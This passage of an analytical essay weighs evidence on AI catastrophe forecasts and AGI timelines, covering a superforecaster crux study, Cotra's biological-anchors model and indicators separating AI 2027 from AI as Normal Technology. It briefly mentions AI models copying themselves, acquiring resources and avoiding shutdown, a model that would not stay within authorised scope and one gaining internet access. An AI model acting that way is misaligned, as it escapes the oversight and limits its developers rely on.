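The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. In a closing survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that long theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group said that alignment is hard, progress is fast and competition makes companies careless.

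### What a crux is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. An alarming event makes a poor crux if it is almost impossible, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. *Value of information* takes both into account by measuring how much a person expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

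This is the log score an honest forecaster expects to receive, with the minus sign removed. Suppose a crux has probability c, and the forecast becomes p₁ if it happens and p₀ if it doesn't. Then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one:

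0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

Anyone who expects to be more worried on average after hearing the answer ought to be more worried already.

In this example, the uncertainty falls by about 5%, from 0.562 to an average of 0.533. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. The median concerned participant's own best question was about as informative as the example. The median sceptic's best question removed nearly 10% of the uncertainty, about as much as a question whose answer would move a 1% forecast to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

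The researchers also measured how much the answer to each crux would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, since a crux can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test environment.

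For a typical pair, this is how the answer would change their forecasts of catastrophe:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| METR does not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The pair's combined probability for such a finding was about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than before. The researchers calculate a 5.35% reduction because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

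If METR found these abilities, this pair would disagree more. The gap shrinks on average because both think METR probably won't find them, and several years without such a finding would reassure the concerned participant. The median sceptic would react more strongly than the sceptic in the table, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

### Why benchmark progress was a weak crux

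The questions about what AI would be able to do were among the least useful. The table shows the median probability each group gave to some of the events, and the share of a participant's uncertainty about catastrophe that learning the answer would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Probability, concerned | Probability, sceptics | Uncertainty removed, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
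| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| AI alone writes published review articles and hit apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
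| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group about coding and twice as confident about mathematics. They could hardly treat such progress as evidence against their own view. The reason becomes clearer if we split a forecast of catastrophe in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe if it does).

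The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by these figures implies that, if AI became that capable, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.13% according to the sceptics and 23% according to the concerned. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but nearly all of the disagreement is about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about whether AI will become that capable.

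The two groups did disagree about how fast AI would progress later on. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to keep needing people, and thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. Benchmarks that AI could pass by 2030 would test little of this disagreement.

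A sceptic's current forecast also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%.

Participants also disagreed about how rapid economic growth would bear on the risk of catastrophe. One longer-range question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten people said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

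The two groups had different best cruxes because they were unsure about different things. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether an AI would seek power in the real world, for instance by swinging an election on its own. The concerned group cared more about alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed that a theoretical solution should work, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

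For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is sensible, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it makes it harder for the groups to persuade each other. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried would widen the disagreement by about 10%, because only one of the two would listen to those researchers.

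These results rest on 22 people's predictions of what they would think, and those predictions may be wrong. Participants spent about ten minutes each on most of the questions. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two mass-death events of increasing size by 2030. After about an hour, the median was 17%. Concerned participants also said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some changed their forecasts during the project because of policy news.

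The study also didn't include a question about several surprises happening at once. A sceptic who isn't worried by AI solving mathematical problems might react differently if it also began acquiring money and resisting shutdown. The study is good evidence that a single benchmark result won't settle the argument about catastrophe, but weaker evidence about how a decade of rapid progress would affect it.

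### Forecasts over decades

Most research on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and others on slow-moving variables in world politics. On at least some types of question, experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than a simple extrapolation from the past frequency of such events, but they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

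The study gives some hope for long-range forecasts, because expertise remained useful for 25 years. But we should be careful about applying it to AI, because experts on a slow-moving variable can learn from decades of fairly stable behaviour, while AI has changed greatly in a few years and nobody has a record of earlier transitions to AGI. The loss of accuracy probably applies to AI more readily than the experts' advantage does. A forecast for 2100 also covers about three times as long a period as the study did.

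Small errors compound in forecasts of exponential trends, so a forecaster can pass every short-run test and still be badly wrong about the 2050s. If a forecaster overestimates a quantity's annual growth factor by 10%, the forecast will be 21% too high after two years, and METR's time horizons are too imprecise to reveal an error of that size. After thirty years, the forecast will be about 17 times the true value.

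### Checking the inputs before the answer is due

If a long-run forecast comes from a model, we can check the numbers that went into it before the forecast date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that put AGI around the 2050s. She called it *biological anchors* because it used biology to estimate how much compute AGI would need.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains Cotra's method. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar power. She assumed this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and worked out when developers could afford to meet it. Because nobody knew the true requirement, she averaged several guesses. One of the largest was 10^45 operations, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. GPT-3, the leading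 model at the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her serious error was expecting better algorithms to make compute go 1.3 times as far each year, when the actual figure was about 3. She also made a smaller mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

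Multiplying raw compute by the efficiency of the algorithms gives *effective compute*. Alexander says that Cotra's numbers implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data give 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of that error, measured in logarithms, came from algorithmic progress. In a simplified version of the model, the wait for AGI is

years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(annual growth factor).

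Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. The table shows how long it would take to cover that distance, and distances ten times smaller and larger, at a constant rate. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave later dates.

| Distance to AGI | Cotra's growth (3.6-fold) | Algorithms corrected (8.3-fold) | All growth corrected (10.7-fold) |
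|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 19.8 years | 12.0 years | 10.7 years |
| 10^12 | 21.6 years | 13.1 years | 11.7 years |
| 10^13 | 23.4 years | 14.1 years | 12.6 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of compute needed moves the forecast date by only a year or two, while correcting the growth rate of efficiency moves it by about ten years. Critics spent much of their effort on the strange biological guesses, which affected the date far less than this ordinary-looking growth rate.

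A careful reader could have doubted that number as soon as the report appeared. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months.

She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task. Her figure of 30% a year means halving about every 32 months. The requirement was actually halving about every eight months, so even the study's original figure would have been much too slow. Later research found that the measured speed can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the available savings.

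In an early critique, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the evidence for this input was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. So by about 2022, some three decades before the forecast's central date, there were good reasons to revise it. John Crox published a fuller check in 2025, using Epoch AI's data to grade Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

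Cotra's case also suggests that a forecaster with a good early record can still get the long-run date wrong. She correctly expected huge data centres and steady gains from more compute, but her date looks about twenty years too late. Yudkowsky had rejected her method and expected AGI sooner, partly because he thought a new paradigm would invalidate her calculation. Alexander thinks that no such paradigm has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect an earlier date. Cotra would therefore score better than Yudkowsky on how AI has improved so far, but worse on the date.

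One reader objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a single bad input may not be the real explanation. The reader suggested that social pressure may have made a date in the 2050s feel reasonable, and that if the figure for algorithms had been higher, some other figure would have been lower. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because she had found only one suitable study. The reader answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast to 2040, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

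The reader is right that the model had room for adjustment, but this doesn't show that anyone adjusted it to please other people. Forecasters can reduce that suspicion by publishing a range for each input before they calculate a date. They should also find out which inputs move the date most and spend their time on those.

Good inputs can't confirm a model's forecast. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that opinion is also a forecast. Davidson's model also assumes that AI will speed up its own development. Although we can check spending, chip prices and algorithms every year, we can't check how much compute AGI needs until someone builds it.

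## Which observations would separate the two sides

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November, the two teams published a joint article in Asterisk about what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

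### What both sides expect

By *strong AGI* the two groups mean a system that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything they can do, only faster and more cheaply. Until such a system exists, they expect much the same things:

- AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI will mostly be a tool. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because the remaining parts will hold it back.
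- Businesses will adopt AI gradually, as they learn to trust it and reorganise their work.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year most people will still have work to do, and AI will not be discovering new science independently.

They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore named an event that would prove them wrong, but a reader who waits for it will find out too late to act on the answer.

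The prediction about benchmarks is coming true. FrontierMath Tier 4 is already saturated, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that the joint article had named. That score depended on software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 62.7% with standard software.

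These benchmark scores should not count in favor of either side. If both sides had given an 80% chance that most benchmarks would saturate by 2028, the likelihood ratio for that outcome would be 1.

Two sides can expect the same thing with different confidence, though. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Suppose it gave that a 65% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 98%. The likelihood ratio would then favour Narayanan and Kapoor by about 1.5 to 1 if strong AGI has not arrived by 2029, and *AI 2027* by 17.5 to 1 if it has. So an event that both sides call unlikely could still decide between them. The expectation about scientific discovery may fail first, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026, but it will be hard to tell how much of that work AI did independently.

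### Where their forecasts part

When the joint article came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two sides disagreed about whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, and about how long AI would keep failing at simple errands. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought developers would probably fix these failures within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

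In early 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts concluded that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence would come earlier, but worried that people would ignore it because none of it would be conclusive. Second Thoughts then changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

The two sides' forecasts have diverged further, and 2027 is now a better test of them than anything the workshop found. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought forward their forecasts of an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included faster growth in time horizons and the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year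 nine months after its release. By November, Lifland and his co-authors thought AI would probably automate AI research fully in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they expect 2027 to look much like 2025.

The evidence that persuaded the *AI 2027* authors may not persuade their opponents, who already expected benchmark scores to rise. In his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan named observations that would persuade him. One was an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing" because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Another was a general personal assistant that worked out of the box by 2026. He would also take notice if developers created a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely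 in the laboratory. AI-run teams inside the companies would change his mind too.

Cotra and Narayanan spent less time on what would reassure Cotra. She described a range of possibilities, from a single brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to a system that needs billions of examples for every job. She hoped the truth was closer to the second, because dangers would then appear in small forms first. Evidence that AI needs a large amount of new real-world data for each occupation should therefore make her less worried about a sudden change.

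Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong on many points at once. In that case, several of these observations should occur close together and would not count as independent evidence.

### Research uplift

Research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, bears most directly on the dispute. It is also the hardest indicator for outsiders to observe, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* pointed out in 2025. AI companies have since begun to publish some figures on it.

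On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure for February was under 1%. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the narrowest level. Claude investigated how people and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5, but AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work.

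Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement, and the rater is the product. But even a perfect index of this kind would not measure the speed of research. *Amdahl's law* gives the effect of speeding up part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f),

where s is the share of the original working time that gets faster and f is how many times faster it gets. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the speedup would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35. Claude also helps with most of the rest. If 26% of the work became ten times as fast, 64% became one and a half times as fast and 10% stayed the same, the overall speedup would be about 1.8. These numbers are invented, but they show how the index could rise more than 26-fold while progress less than doubled.

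METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the improvement to AI, but considers that share very uncertain. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that its index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam makes much the same objection to most charts of AI progress. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

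Employees' own estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

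The two sides disagree about whether AI's speedup of research will keep growing, so a doubling of pace is not enough to separate them. The slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch* includes AI that makes human researchers twice as fast but has still done nothing earth-shaking by 2035. The joint article also predicts a moderate speedup from partial automation. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress and saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, which somewhat favours *AI 2027*. If Claude led 80% of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027 and progress was still only twice as fast as before, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. A pace four times the old rate would make it much harder to defend their view that outside bottlenecks will prevent an explosion.

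OpenAI's latest release adds a little evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, and they describe what a model could do rather than what it has done. Data OpenAI published the same month on what its models have done showed only a small increase in its rate of progress.

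### Long and untidy tasks

Anyone with a subscription can test whether AI runs errands reliably, so outsiders don't have to trust a company's account. OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra included looking for a paediatrician, making an appointment at a motor-vehicle office and filling in a tax form. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

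A 72.6% success rate is impressive but far from reliable. At that rate, an assistant given ten tasks of similar difficulty would complete all ten only about 4% of the time, assuming each result is independent. Demonstrations are also weak evidence of reliability, because a company chooses which ones to show. If an agent completes n tasks without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore have to make about 3,000 successful bookings in a row to show, with that confidence, that it fails less than once in a thousand.

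Such a result would be strong evidence, although *AI 2027* doesn't confidently predict it before 2030 either. We would learn very little from its absence, since both sides said it would not surprise them.

The tasks also need to stay the same. Cotra discusses a proposal to track the share of real problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will use it for all problems of that kind, leaving the ones it can't solve. The share could then stay flat while AI improved every month. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They have taken a side in the dispute, but other researchers could check a public set of tests.

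### Work that a computer cannot mark

If training on mathematics and code makes AI better at work without clear answers, Cotra's fear becomes more plausible. *What Indicators Should We Watch* suggests watching whether AI can draft a marketing campaign, which would require searching a company's files for information about the product, the customers and the results of past campaigns. A panel could compare AI campaigns with human ones without knowing which were which, though it would take longer to find out which campaigns led to sales.

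Running a marketing campaign well doesn't prove that a model can transfer skills from other tasks, because the developer may have trained it on thousands of such campaigns. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a cleaner test, in which a model has to learn a language from a phrasebook when that language was not in its training data. Cotra was dissatisfied with an existing attempt because it didn't require fluency. Even with a better version, it would be hard to confirm that the language was absent from the training data, because companies keep that data secret.

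Forecasting avoids part of this problem, because a model can't be trained on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test ethically. Scott Alexander disagrees about forecasting, because he sees no reason why evolution would have brought humans close to the limit of forecasting ability.

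A forecasting tournament could settle this in a year or two. The organisers would have to decide which tools the human team may use, because Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability. If both teams use the same AI, a draw would be unsurprising. A clear win for AI over a well-equipped human team would be evidence against their view of human limits, but only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

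### Revenue and adoption

Revenue figures are evidence that customers find AI useful. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would have annual revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and by spring the industry was ahead of that path. Kokotajlo argues that revenue reflects real-world capabilities quite directly. *Second Thoughts* put the combined annual rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and called this extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for one as capable as the benchmarks imply. Both descriptions are fair, so total revenue cannot separate the two sides.

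It would be more useful to know who is paying. If most of the revenue growth comes from programmers, that fits the view that AI is strongest where computers can check its work. Rapid growth in sales to law firms, hospitals and factories would challenge Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. The companies choose which figures to release, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which should eventually give readers audited accounts, but the planned sale also gives the company a reason to look as successful as possible before then.

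Counts of users can also mislead. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which is often cited by people who think AI is spreading unusually fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. In a survey they cite, most American doctors said they used AI, but much of this use was for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

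Slow growth in national productivity would not show which side is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that companies often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and that electricity took decades to affect productivity statistics. Those who expect rapid change add that today's figures are a poor guide to the effects of AI that could solve its own adoption problems. For the next year or two, national statistics are among the least informative evidence, although they are the easiest to check.

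### Unreleased models and missing data

Most public charts show released models, but the acceleration METR found at Anthropic involves models the company has not released. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026.

Suppose the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year and companies begin to wait three months longer before releasing their models. The public score will rise by only 10.5 points that year, though progress inside the companies hasn't changed. If the companies return to the old schedule the next year, the public score will rise by 17.5 points and look like an acceleration. A larger slowdown is harder to explain this way, because companies would have to delay their models by nearly eight extra months to turn a 14-point rise into one below 5 points.

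A single release decision can also affect a test with a fixed closing date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in November, too late to count in a test that closed at the end of October. InfoCity reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

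Companies may also stop publishing a figure or change how they calculate it. Anthropic's index has so far compared February with August. A new list of tasks or a new version of Claude as the rater could change next year's result even if the work stayed the same. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on a standard format and letting an outside body check the records, but they may be reluctant to go first, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. A missing figure should not count for either side unless the company had promised to publish it regardless of the result.

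### Pauses and conditional forecasts

A deliberate slowdown could leave both sides' forecasts untested. If companies stopped training their best models for most of 2027, defenders of *AI 2027* could reasonably say that its forecast assumed nobody would do this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that they never predicted how fast capabilities would grow. They also describe their view as partly a prescription, and say human choices could still lead to a future like the one in *AI 2027*.

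The pauses in AI training so far have been too short to explain a year of slow progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

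The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. At 14 ECI points a year, a 25-day delay amounts to about one point. If time horizons double every four months, the same delay leaves them about 13% shorter, which is far less than the usual error in METR's estimates. The security work may have delayed OpenAI by more than 25 days, but other companies were still training models.

A longer slowdown is possible. Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary worldwide one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not. If companies do coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic's automation figures will probably change too.

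A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is one, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. There is nothing wrong with this, since a forecast of how technology will develop shouldn't have to predict politics as well. But if the condition fails, nothing that happens can count against the forecast. A forecaster can avoid this by also giving a probability for the condition and another for what happens if it fails. The overall probability is then

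P(event) = P(event | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose a forecaster gives the automation of AI research a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall forecast is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 42%. If a slowdown happens and AI research is not automated, we can't score the 60% forecast, which assumed no slowdown, but the overall forecast still gets a Brier score of 0.18. We can also score the 40% forecast, which makes it harder for the forecaster to treat every slowdown as a surprise.

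The forecaster must also define a slowdown in advance. Otherwise, they might use an 11-day pause at one company to excuse a failed forecast in December. A workable rule might count a slowdown only if at least two of the three leading companies stop training their best models for 60 days or more during the year. A shorter pause would only extend the deadline by its length.

### Reading one year's evidence

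The table is for a reader who starts 2027 giving equal odds to the view in *AI 2027* and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. The last column gives a rough judgement of how that reader should weigh the two views after each observation, taken alone.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor | Likely confounder | Where it should leave a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates most present benchmarks | Expected | Expected | Companies train for the tests | Still at 50% |
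| An outside evaluator finds progress at a leading company at four times the old rate | Likely without a slowdown | Unlikely | Redacted evidence; an index of easily checked tasks | About 85% for *AI 2027* |
| AI leads most research at a leading company, but progress is only twice as fast as before | Unlikely | Likely, if automation gets that far | A shortage of computing power; a changed index | About 70% for Narayanan and Kapoor |
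| An agent books travel and shops with under one failure in 1,000 | Possible | Very unlikely | Hidden human help; websites redesigned for agents | About 80% for *AI 2027* |
| Agents still fail at such errands | No surprise | Expected | Companies neglect consumer products | 50–55% for Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI clearly beats well-equipped human teams at forecasting world events | Plausible | Unlikely | Restrictions on the humans' tools | About 60% for *AI 2027* |
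| AI companies' revenue triples, mostly from programming | Expected | Compatible | Selective figures | About 55% for *AI 2027* |
| Law firms, hospitals and factories reorganise around AI within the year | Possible | Very unlikely | Trials that companies report as full adoption | About 75% for *AI 2027* |
| National productivity barely changes | Expected before strong AGI | Expected | Delays between investment and results | Still at 50% |
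| Progress slows, including in unreleased models, with no long pause | Unlikely | Compatible | Saturated tests; a gap between generations of models | About 70% for Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Progress slows during a long, deliberate pause | Outside the forecast | Compatible | The pause itself | Close to 50% |
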